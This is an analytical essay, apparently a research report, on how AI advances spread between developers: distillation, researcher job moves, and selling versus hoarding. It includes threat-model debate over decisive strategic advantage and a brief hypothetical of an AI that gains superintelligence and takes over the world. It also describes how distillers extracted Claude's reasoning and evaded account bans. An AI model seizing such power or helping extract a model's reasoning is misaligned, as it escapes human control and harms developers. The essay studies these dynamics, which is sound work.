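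The difference is clearest when the leader stops releasing models. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every six months, and a follower with no research of its own uses distillation to reach 80% of the last released model. The leader is five times as capable as the follower a year after that release, and 20 times as capable after two years. If the follower instead reaches the 80% level after three months and then doubles its capability every year through its own research, the leader is three times as capable after one year and six times as capable after two.

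Distillation would therefore make two developers look closer in their ability to make progress than they are. Anyone judging whether a takeoff might become local would want to know how much of a follower's performance came from a rival's outputs, and test scores don't measure this.

Capability and insight shouldn't be separated too sharply, partly because a rival's model can do more than provide answers to imitate. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says distillers may use its models to create tens of thousands of practice tasks. These uses help a follower run its own training process, provided it already knows which process to run.

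The other reason is that the copied capability may be skill at AI research. A student that has learned to design experiments and write training code from a stronger model could help its owner find the missing insight. Distillation would then raise the follower's rate of progress as well as its current level. The student would probably be worse at research than its teacher, so this alone wouldn't let the follower catch up. But any developer that sells access to the AI that does its research would find a lead harder to keep.

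### Hiding the reasoning or withholding the model

A developer can make copying harder without keeping its achievements secret. OpenAI tried to do this by hiding o1's chains of thought, and Huang and colleagues tested how well it worked by distilling o1-mini, a smaller version of o1. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) explains that o1-mini showed only summaries of its reasoning, so the team prompted it to expand them into longer chains. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of these samples.

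Their student solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had released in September. A difference of one problem means little. The student's teacher, o1-mini, solved 21, so the student reached 62% of its teacher's score. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, which learned from complete chains of thought, reached 91% of R1's score. The two experiments also used different starting models and amounts of data, so the difference can't all be attributed to hidden reasoning. Still, hiding the reasoning seems to have made copying less effective without preventing it.

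Distillers apparently think a model's reasoning is worth a lot of effort to obtain. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and that Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic now looks for requests like these, and is trying to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. Toner warned that strict measures would also block some legitimate users. Enforcement is also difficult because companies that resell access can replace a banned account immediately. Anthropic says one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

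Hiding the reasoning does much less to stop reconstruction. OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning worked, so DeepSeek didn't need to see o1's hidden reasoning to learn this. DeepSeek also tried its method on a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1, so that model could not have learned from o1's outputs. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the AIME, while the standard version of the same model scored 7.9%.

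Withholding a model altogether prevents distillation but may not stop reconstruction. Nobody outside DeepMind could run AlphaFold 2 in early 2021, so Baek's team had no outputs to train on at scale, but the published results and the conference talk were enough for a reconstruction. To prevent both, a developer also has to keep the result secret.

| What the developer does | Reconstruction | Distillation |
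|---|---|---|
| Publishes the method and releases the model with its reasoning, as with DeepSeek-R1 | Needs little guesswork | Easy |
| Sells access but hides the reasoning, as with o1 | Possible from the announcement and tests of the model | Possible, but less effective |
| Announces the result but withholds the model, as with AlphaFold 2 at first | Possible for skilled rivals | Impossible without stolen outputs |
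| Uses the model in-house and says nothing | Has nothing public to start from | Impossible without stolen outputs |

Even a developer that says nothing can lose its lead when others find the insight independently, as GCHQ did in cryptography.

A developer could also give its best model only to selected customers, whom it can watch more closely than thousands of anonymous accounts. Or it might have to withdraw a model that is already public. In June 2026, after the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company shut off access for everyone (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*). Withdrawing a model stops rivals from collecting more outputs, but they keep the ones they already have.

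Finally, a developer can keep its best model private and sell a smaller one distilled from it. Rivals can then copy only the smaller model, so their copies may lack much of the original's knowledge. But if people can barely tell the two models apart in ordinary use, as with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, rivals may still get much of the larger model's ability by copying the smaller one.

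## What researchers carry when they change employers

A developer can refuse to release a model, but it has to tell its own researchers how the model works. When one of them joins a rival, the rival may learn about results the developer has never announced.

### What leaves and what stays behind

The easiest thing to take to a new job is the knowledge that an approach works. Rivals can learn this from a public announcement, but a recruit can tell them months earlier. A recruit may also know what didn't work. The economists Reinmuth and Rockall, who study how inventors move between firms, say inventors carry knowledge of failed experiments and abandoned ideas with them. Developers rarely publish their failures, though DeepSeek did for its reasoning model.

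Researchers also take tacit knowledge with them. *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999) describes this as skill that employees acquire through experience, rather than information that is easy to write down. An engineer who has trained many large models may sense within hours that a training run is going wrong, without being able to give a rule for it.

Samuel Slater's move from England to the United States in 1789 is an old example. Slater had learned to run Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines as an apprentice. British law forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate, and he took no drawings with him. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown had already bought machines of this kind, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them, and they were spinning cotton by the end of 1790. Brown already had the idea and the equipment,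 so he gained mostly skill by hiring Slater.

In the earlier example, a project that spent two months testing each of ten approaches took 11 months on average to find the one that worked. A recruit who names the right approach cuts this to two months, provided the project gets it working at the first attempt. If the project lacks practical skill and succeeds in only one attempt in three, it needs six months on average even knowing the right approach, and it might give up too soon. A recruit who has done the work before could prevent most of that delay.

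A recruit who obeys the law leaves behind the old employer's code, data, tools for running experiments and computing power, as well as their colleagues. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out that research depends on trust, institutional knowledge and long-standing teams. Someone who understood one part of a large system may achieve little without the people who understood the rest, so rivals have a reason to hire several members of a team at once.

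Inside knowledge doesn't remove the need for experiments either. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could have learned everything they needed from other developers, they could have skipped most of those experiments.

### Evidence from non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining or founding a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such agreements since the 1870s, while Massachusetts long enforced them. Gilson argued that this difference helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston.

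He built on a 1994 book by AnnaLee Saxenian that compared the two regions. In 1965 Route 128 had roughly three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley, but between 1975 and 1990 Silicon Valley added three times as many as Route 128 did. Saxenian credited a culture in which engineers moved easily between firms and took what they knew with them. Staff turnover at Silicon Valley's electronics firms averaged more than 35% a year in the 1970s.

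Gilson thought the law had shaped the culture. Each firm would have liked to keep its own engineers while hiring everyone else's, even though the region as a whole gained when engineers moved between firms. California's rule prevented firms from using contracts to keep their engineers from leaving for competitors.

Two regions can differ in many ways, so the comparison can't settle the matter. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2005) checked whether Californians changed jobs more often, using a national survey that asked people each month whether they still had the same employer. The paper's main sample was 2,972 college-educated men who worked in the computer industry between 1994 and 2001.

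About 2% of these men changed employers in an average month. Working in Silicon Valley raised the rate by more than 40% of that average. But Los Angeles and San Diego had similar rates, and working anywhere in California raised the rate by 56% of the average. Californians in other industries didn't move unusually often. This fits Gilson's account fairly well.

The result changed when Fallick and colleagues counted only moves between computer firms, which are the most likely to help a competitor. Silicon Valley still had a high rate, but the other Californian cities didn't, although they had the same law. The industry's boundaries are hard to draw, which may explain some of this. Fallick and colleagues also couldn't rule out local culture as a cause.

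Changes in the law provide a better test. Michigan banned non-competes in 1905, but its legislature repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of a general antitrust reform. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used patents to follow 98,468 inventors and compared those in Michigan with those in other states that still refused to enforce non-competes. Moves between employers became less common in Michigan relative to the other states, especially among inventors with narrow specialities, which many AI researchers also have.

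Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, studied changes in state non-compete law across the country between 1991 and 2014. Reinmuth and Rockall did a similar study. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, in *Locked In?*, studied Hawaii's 2015 ban on non-competes for technology workers.

| Study | Change in the law | Effect on job moves | Effect on patents |
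|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Michigan starts to allow enforcement | Down 20% outside car firms | Not estimated |
| Johnson and colleagues | A typical move to stricter enforcement | Down 3.5% | Down 16–18%, weighted by citations |
| Reinmuth and Rockall | A typical move to stricter enforcement | Down 31% after five years | Down 14% |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Hawaii bans non-competes in technology | Up 11% | Not estimated |

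The effect on job moves has the same direction in all four studies, but its size differs. One reason may be that a move shows up in patent data only when an inventor patents again at a new firm. A law that reduces patenting therefore hides some moves, and mobility seems to fall further than it did. Using simulated moves, Johnson and colleagues estimated that this error made up about two thirds of the apparent fall. If Reinmuth and Rockall's figure contains a similar error, the true effect is well below 31%.

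A 3.5% fall in inventors' moves seems too small to explain a 16–18% fall in patents. Either the lost moves were unusually valuable, or stricter laws harmed innovation in other ways too. Johnson and colleagues found that patenting fell most in the fields where moves fell most. They also found that patents citing other American firms fell more than patents that didn't, as one would expect if less knowledge was spreading. But over the full ten years, that difference could easily have been due to chance.

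Stricter enforcement also led listed companies to spend about 10% more on research and development, presumably because they expected to keep more of the benefit, but they still produced fewer patents. An AI project that stopped its researchers from leaving might likewise lose more from isolation than it gained from secrecy, particularly if researchers also stopped joining it from rivals.

*Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill and Freiberg, describes an experiment in which two finance firms made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, with non-competes assigned at random. Removing a non-compete raised moves between the firms by 30 to 57% but didn't lead to any detectable leak of information. Freelancers on short contracts probably know few secrets, so the result is weak evidence about senior AI researchers. It does show that frequent job changes alone don't prove that valuable knowledge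 is spreading.

### The contest for AI researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, where they can't use ordinary non-competes to keep employees from leaving for the other. Epoch AI thinks being close together probably helps the Bay Area's leading developers more than their rivals elsewhere. Ideas may therefore spread quickly within the leading group without reaching everyone else.

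In 2025 Meta set up a new superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang and spent heavily to hire leading researchers for it. According to Axios, several of these recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Because Meta already had plenty of computing power, its effort is a useful test of how much a developer can gain by hiring. In April 2026 Epoch AI still considered the outcome uncertain.

Google lost two of its best-known researchers in the summer of 2026. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold 2, went to Anthropic. Google had published both methods years earlier, so rivals didn't need to hire either man to learn them. The two men's judgement about what to try next was probably worth more to their new employers than their knowledge of those methods.

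Departing staff also start companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of them had worked on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023 and is now one of OpenAI's closest competitors. This is probably the clearest case in AI of people leaving one leading developer and creating another. But the founders also had to raise a lot of money for computing power, and nobody can separate what they learned at OpenAI from what they worked out afterwards.

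Newer start-ups have had trouble keeping their founders. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, and four of its co-founders left within a year. The fourth, Lilian Weng, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025.

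The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These figures suggest that Anthropic was gaining more knowledge from these rivals than it was losing to them, but they don't show how fast knowledge leaks. To calculate that, an outsider would need to know how many people moved, what they knew and how soon their new employer could use it.

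### What the courts can prevent

Employees who change jobs may not take trade secrets with them. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware start-up io Products and two former Apple employees. Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets* describes the alleged conduct as a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios.

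OpenAI says it is not aware of any evidence that Apple's complaint has merit, and the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection (The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026)). In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction (Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026)). OpenAI has in turn told the court that a former employee took confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). The trial is due in July 2027 (AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026)).

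In an earlier case, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain secrets about the Grok models. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it didn't adequately allege that OpenAI itself had encouraged the theft or used the secrets. The judge allowed xAI to revise the complaint. It is often easier to show that an employee took files than to show that a new employer benefited from them.

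Courts are also slow compared with AI research. Apple's trial will start about a year after the company sued. If capability doubles every eight months, it nearly triples in that time. An injunction can come much sooner, but it works better against copied files than against what a recruit remembers. A judge can order a company to delete a design document, but can hardly stop a recruit from advising colleagues against an experiment that failed elsewhere.

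### Why hiring may not close a gap

Money keeps many researchers from changing employers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around $350,000 a year, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living. Some researchers also want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies go public. A follower has to compensate recruits for whatever they would lose by leaving.

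Researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A leading project with more hardware can attract people even when a rival matches its pay. Epoch AI notes that some researchers move to developers with less computing power, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. But many move to places with more, especially from universities, and most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay in the United States. If the leader gains more knowledge from recruits than it loses through departures, job changes widen its lead.

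A recruit's knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose someone leaves the leader with complete knowledge of its methods, and the new employer needs nine months to rebuild them and train a model. At best, the new employer then has what the leader had when the recruit left. A fixed delay like this leaves it further behind the faster capability grows. General skill at running experiments stays useful longer than knowledge of any particular method, though it too loses value if the field changes direction.

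Compartments also limit what any one recruit can bring, though least for the senior researchers whom rivals are most eager to hire.

### If AI systems do most of the research

Unlike human researchers, AI systems don't leave for other employers. If they do most of a project's research, the project may need only a few people who understand its most important results.

Suppose that 40 people understand an insight and that each has a 5% chance a year of joining a direct rival. On average, the first will move after about six months. A law that cut such moves by a fifth, as in Michigan, would extend the average to a little over seven months. If only five people understood the insight, it would be about four years. The number of people who know a secret can therefore matter far more than the law.

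In the model of leaks between a leader and a follower, the leak rate is 2 a year if a breakthrough takes six months on average to leak, and 0.25 if it takes four years. With β at 0.5, small leads start to widen if capability doubles faster than about every two months in the first case and every 17 months in the second. These thresholds hold only if job moves are the only leak and one recruit can transfer everything. Neither is likely, but the comparison shows how much automation could slow leaks through job moves.

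The remaining people might also have less to pass on. If AI systems chose the experiments, read the results and fixed the faults, the staff might know that a method worked without knowing why, or which alternatives had failed. Much of the tacit skill would be in the AI, so a departing researcher couldn't take it to a rival without stealing the model. The project would also lose less when someone left, because it could run more copies of the AI that did the work.

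A few people could still give away a lot. Somebody would probably have to approve large training runs and decide how to use the results, and that person might need only a sentence to tell a rival where to direct its own AI researchers. If the rival's AI could work out the details, the rival would no longer need to hire someone with years of practice. Automation would then make leaks rarer, but each leak would be more useful to a capable follower.

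Automating research may also increase job-changing before reducing it. Axios reports that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work, and want to use it while they can. When a developer is close to automating its research, its staff could therefore have both very valuable knowledge and a strong reason to seek better offers soon. After that, the developer would need only a few of them and could afford to pay each one much more to stay.

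## Selling an advance or holding it back

An advance can spread against its owner's wishes through copying, theft and job changes, or the owner can sell it. Hanson expected AI projects to trade heavily because firms that trade usually do better than firms that keep everything to themselves. For a takeoff to be local, the leading project needs a good reason to hold its advances back and enough money to do so.

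### The case for selling

Yudkowsky illustrated Hanson's side of the argument with the novelist Stephen King, who sells a book to hundreds of thousands of readers and uses the proceeds to buy other books. King would gain very little by keeping the only copy. If an AI likewise gained far less from using an innovation than from selling it to many other AIs, very few innovations would stay secret. The example was part of Yudkowsky's description of an extremely distributed takeoff, which he thought less likely than a local one.

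Selling also pays for chips, electricity, data and other people's inventions. A project that doesn't sell must find the money elsewhere or do without them.

Hanson had made a broader version of this argument in a 1999 essay, "Dreams of Autarky", parts of which he reposted during the 2008 debate. He thought that people who write about the future habitually expect too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. For example, they imagine space colonies that make everything they need. A self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build, yet hardly anyone wants one. He saw the local takeoff as a similar dream, because it requires a small group to keep making advances in one field without outside help, and those advances alone to be enough to take over the world. Hanson agreed that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and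 they remain far ahead.

A reader replied that a company such as Google could keep many of its own tools to itself and still use whatever the rest of the world published or sold. It would lose only the revenue from selling those tools, and it could absorb that loss gradually. Yudkowsky's institute had a similar plan. According to *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he said it would keep "all of our most important insights private" and hoped everyone else would publish theirs.

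The comparison with King is also misleading because a developer that buys a better training method becomes a stronger competitor, whereas someone who buys a novel doesn't become a better novelist and win over King's readers. The seller has to weigh the price it receives against the customers it may lose. If AI is improving itself, the buyer could also reach the next advance before the seller does.

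Hanson suggested in 2008 that projects could reduce this conflict by sharing information or buying shares in each other. Google has done something like this by investing billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Shares spread the profits from an advance, but they don't by themselves give shareholders the method behind it. A takeoff could therefore be local in capability even if many investors profited from it.

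### Whether AI designs became easy to share

Selling an AI advance also requires a buyer who can use it. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. In his example, two AIs with identical code each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so they in effect think in different languages. Exchange would be much harder between AIs that also had different designs. Programmers at the time sometimes shared raw data, such as records of chess games, but each new program had to learn from the data afresh.

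Yudkowsky expected the same difficulty to stop AIs from trading improvements to their code. He thought major insights might still be well worth selling, but only an AI that could do AI theory would know how to apply them, and he expected the takeoff to begin before there were many such AIs.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* (2008) that new technologies nearly always begin with a confusing variety of designs. Early inventors, for example, built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. People then learn what works best, and designs become more attractive as more people use them. Developers who follow common standards can build on one another's improvements, so Hanson thought they would usually beat loners who started from scratch.

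He was right that designs would converge. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, and the same design can handle images and speech. An improvement to one developer's training method will therefore often work for another developer. Yudkowsky had focused on whether AIs could trade improvements with each other, but human engineers have been able to move improvements between projects without waiting for AIs that understand AI theory.

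The evidence on learned content is more mixed. If two models began as copies of the same model, engineers can sometimes combine their skills by averaging their weights. They can also attach a trained image model to a language model. But there is no comparably simple way to move a skill between two language models that were trained separately from scratch. Developers mostly train each new generation again, much as Yudkowsky would have expected. They can still pass on what one model has learned to another as text, through distillation. Ordinary human language has largely served as the common language that Yudkowsky thought would be hard to set up.

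Hanson was wrong about where the content would come from. He thought well of Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering facts and rules by hand since 1984. He said that expecting human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture was "pure fantasy". Language models have since learned far more from raw text than Cyc did from its rules.

Common designs make sharing easier without making developers want to share. The companies with the strongest models in late 2026 keep their weights and most of their training methods private, while using what others publish. Compatibility may give them more reason to keep their methods secret, since rivals can quickly use any that leak.

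### When keeping an advance pays better

Yudkowsky thought the argument for trade would fail if a project could exploit a discovery quickly enough. He imagined a trick that gives its finder superintelligence within five seconds. Another AI might offer a billion dollars for it, payable in one second, but the finder would have no reason to sell, because it could wait five seconds, take over the world and have far more than any buyer could pay. His reasoning applies when the buyer and seller have different goals.

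Real discoveries take longer to exploit, so the seller has to compare the money with what it could achieve by keeping the discovery private. Suppose a project can sell a training method for enough money to triple its computing power by the end of the year. Selling gives its rivals the method too, so the project loses its advantage in knowledge. If it keeps the method, it earns nothing, but its better AI helps it find further improvements, and its private advantage grows by a fixed percentage each month. For simplicity, assume that a threefold advantage in knowledge is worth the same as three times the computing power.

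If the private advantage grows by 5% a month, it reaches a factor of only 1.8 after a year, so the project should sell. At 10% a month, it reaches 3.1, and holding the advance back is slightly better than selling. At 30% a month, it reaches 23, and buyers would have to offer far more money to make selling the better choice.

Keeping the method secret is risky because it may leak. If the private advantage grows 10% a month, it takes almost a year to pass a factor of three. A leak after ten months would end the advantage, and the project would have earned nothing from selling the method. At 30% a month, the advantage passes a factor of three in a little over four months. Faster growth makes secrecy more profitable and shortens the time the secret has to last.

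Firms have long sold their inventions, which is consistent with this, because very few inventions have helped their owners make further ones fast enough for the gains to compound at anything like 10% a month. That history is good evidence about how AI developers will behave while their private gains compound slowly, but much weaker evidence about what they would do once AI was greatly speeding up their research.

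### Who could afford to hoard

The most detailed discussion of the money involved began with a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast. He considered a "soft" takeoff, which would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread over many projects. He argued that one project might still pull far ahead by hoarding its advances (using them only in-house).

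In his model, a hoarder can pull ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Suppose ten projects each discover ten ideas a year, and nine of them publish everything. After a year the hoarder can use all 100 ideas, while each of the others can use only 90. After five years the hoarder is 50 ideas ahead. If a project with more ideas also discovers new ones faster, the gap grows more quickly.

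Paul Christiano objected that real firms, besides publishing or hoarding their inventions, also charge one another to use them. In his view, the payments let a firm develop more inventions, so a project that refused to sell would end up with fewer than competitors that sold theirs. He added that AI progress depends mostly on computing power, energy, data and other software, rather than on a few brilliant people talking to each other. Even if every idea were public, a project would still need to buy physical equipment from the rest of the economy. If a project's inventions made it much more productive than everyone else, he argued, it could take over the world in the ordinary way, by selling products.

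Kokotajlo accepted that projects that hoarded their advances would lose in the long run, but thought they could last for several years. DeepMind had not yet made a profit and was, he said, losing something like a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered. Armed forces also routinely keep their technology to themselves. He doubted that a company could take over the world by selling products, because governments would tax or nationalise it, or others would copy it.

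Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, then pointed out a problem with relying on investors. If AI research were making the economy grow as fast as Kokotajlo assumed, at least a tenth of the world's output would probably go into that research. Not even Google could spend on that scale without trying to earn some of the money back quickly. Kokotajlo found this persuasive. Investors who could afford a leading project one year would be poor compared with the next year's, so a hoarder's share of research spending would fall and its lead would shrink.

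Kokotajlo then suggested two ways around the problem. First, AI might start improving AI long before the wider economy grew much faster, and so before the boom had made the hoarder's investors relatively poor. Dai thought this possible if progress depended mainly on insights and the leading projects were willing to give up short-term profits, but he doubted that they would be. Second, a government could tax the whole booming economy to fund a secret project, whose budget would then grow along with everyone else's. Christiano had already agreed that a major power might pull ahead of others in technology, and he and Kokotajlo mainly disagreed about companies.

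They also disagreed about whether the other projects could combine against a hoarder. Kokotajlo thought a large coalition would leak, because it would involve many people and organisations. The hoarder could then use the coalition's discoveries as well as its own. Christiano doubted that protection from spying would be worth as much to the hoarder as the trade it gave up.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his argument, which none of the commenters had noticed. He explained it in early 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example above, a project that is 50 ideas behind and gains 90 a year needs almost seven months to reach the hoarder's present total. If every project becomes ten times as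 productive, the trailing project gains 900 ideas a year and needs only about 20 days, so the hoarder loses most of its lead in time even though it is still 50 ideas ahead.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two cars driving onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before an identical car, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap stays at three seconds. Having most new ideas public is like having a strong wind push both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

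He had assumed that a project could keep the same lead in months while progress sped up, so he thought a lead of a few months might become decisive. After finding the mistake, he concluded that a project responsible for only a small part of overall progress would find it very hard to keep such a lead. A project gains most from holding back its advances if it already does a large share of the world's AI research.

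Kokotajlo also listed things that could lengthen a lead. A project known to be ahead attracts staff and investors, and one with many customers can learn from the data they provide. A project would lose these benefits if it hid its achievements completely, so it has some reason to sell or at least show what it can do.

### Selling the service and keeping the method

Dai suggested a compromise that avoids much of this conflict. A company could sell the use of its AI but keep its development methods secret. Google similarly lets anyone use its search engine without revealing how it ranks web pages.

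Selling a service also avoids a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't tell what an idea is worth without learning what it is, and then no longer needs to pay for it. Suppose one developer offers to sell another a training method that it says will halve costs. The buyer will want to know whether the method would work with its own data and hardware, and an honest answer might reveal the most important part of the method. Even after a sale, the buyer could leak or resell the method, which might leave the original owner with no other buyers.

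A patent lets inventors describe an invention without losing the right to charge for it, and a confidentiality agreement may stop a prospective buyer from using what it hears. Both are hard to enforce for training methods, because outsiders can't easily see how a rival trained its model. A buyer can instead acquire the whole company, as large technology companies often do with start-ups.

A developer can sell access to a model without revealing how it trained the model. Customers can try it on a few tasks, see whether the answers are good, and then pay for more.

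Adding this choice to the earlier example changes the result. Suppose selling the service earns as much as selling the method, again enough to triple the project's computing power by the end of the year. Suppose also that serving customers takes up two fifths of its present computing power and slows the growth of its private advantage by the same proportion, from 10% a month to 6%. The table gives the project's total advantage after one year, compared with doing none of these things.

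| Growth of the private advantage if the project sells nothing | Keep everything in-house | Sell the method | Sell only the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a month | 1.8 times | 3 times | 4.3 times |
| 10% a month | 3.1 times | 3 times | 6.0 times |
| 30% a month | 23 times | 3 times | 22 times |
| 50% a month | 130 times | 3 times | 70 times |

Selling the service is the best choice until the private advantage grows by about 28% a month, which means doubling roughly every three months. Above that rate, the project gains more by using all its computing power for research. The exact threshold depends on the invented inputs, but some threshold exists as long as serving customers slows research. A project with no wish to dominate the world could still stop selling because its chips had become more valuable to it than to its customers.

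Dai's compromise describes well how the leading developers operate in 2026. They sell access to their models, publish little about how they train them, and use stronger models in-house. Late in the year, two mathematical results gave outsiders some evidence of what the unreleased models could do. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a paper that refuted two standard assumptions about how much time certain computing problems require. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in six papers dated December 4. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check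 each step.

These developers kept the models but announced the results, so they were not hoarding in the strictest sense. They may have delayed release for other reasons, such as unfinished safety tests or the cost of running the models for millions of customers. Whatever the reason, a developer that uses a model for months before selling access to it gives its own researchers a better tool than any rival can pay to use.

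Selling access also has drawbacks besides distillation. Dai also wanted companies to stop customers from using the service for AI research, which is much harder with today's models than with a search engine. Google's search engine doesn't help anyone much in building a better one, but a model that writes good code can help a rival train its own models, and a request to fix a fault in training software looks much like any other programming request. Selling such a model therefore speeds up competitors' research as well as funding the developer's own.

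A developer can limit this effect by keeping its best model in-house for a few months before each release. A fixed delay creates a larger gap when progress is faster, so a delay that hardly matters to competitors now could give the developer a very large research advantage during a takeoff.

### The pressure to sell

Anthropic's accounts, disclosed in preparation for a stock market listing, show how much revenue a leading developer would give up if it stopped selling. Its revenue from July to September 2026 was $16.95 billion, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of it came from customers paying for the tokens its models processed, which is the kind of sale Dai had in mind.

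Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months (AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). At the third-quarter rate, its revenue over those 12 months would be about $68 billion, slightly less than this spending alone. The full commitment equals about 13 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic can hardly meet it without selling far more than it does now.

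Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144% to about 47%. Anthropic went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. So even a company with sales as large as Anthropic's can struggle to cover its costs.

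By a rough calculation, customers covered about three quarters of Anthropic's costs in the first nine months of 2026. If it had stopped selling, investors would have had to cover all of them. AP reports a net loss of $104 billion for the period, but $94 billion of this was an accounting charge related to financing agreements. Without the charge, Anthropic lost about $10 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion.

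This supports Christiano's view of independent companies. The $70 billion that Anthropic must spend within a year is about 70 times the annual loss that Kokotajlo attributed to DeepMind in 2019. Investors may be willing to risk much more now than they were then, especially if a project could persuade them that it was close to an enormous advance. But the project would have to show them some evidence, and its secret would become harder to keep as it convinced more people.

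A project with a rich parent company or a government behind it could hold back an advance for longer. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from businesses that don't depend on selling access to its AI models. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $70 billion would be 1% of its budget. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore much stronger for a state, or for a developer a state has taken over, than for a company that has to pay for its own computing power.

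A company under pressure to earn money can still keep its best model to itself, as long as it sells one that customers prefer to the alternatives. The larger its lead, the more it can hold back without losing revenue. A developer that is barely ahead must release nearly everything it has, or its customers will move to a competitor. One that is far ahead can sell an older model that is still the best on the market and use the stronger one for research.

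## How far apart AI developers are and what explains the gaps

Rivals can copy a developer's models, hire its staff, break into its systems or make the same discovery themselves. Nobody can measure all of these routes separately, but their combined effect shows in the gap between developers' models on the same tests. Differences in computing power also affect this gap, so a large one may be only weak evidence that a developer has kept its ideas secret. But a small gap between developers with very different amounts of hardware is good evidence that ideas spread.

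### How an index turns test scores into a gap

A single test is a poor measure of the gap, because developers can train for it and the best models eventually score close to 100%. Several organisations therefore combine many tests into one index.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis averages a model's results on a range of tests, including programming, office work and factual knowledge. Models with equal averages can still differ greatly. On the firm's knowledge test, a model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer and gets nothing for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's model of that name answered 50% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%. They scored almost the same, 42 and 43, because Argon gave wrong answers to only 15% of the questions it didn't get right and declined to answer the rest,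 while Astra gave wrong answers to 51%.

Epoch AI's index uses a method that Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A guide to the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that it relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

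1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

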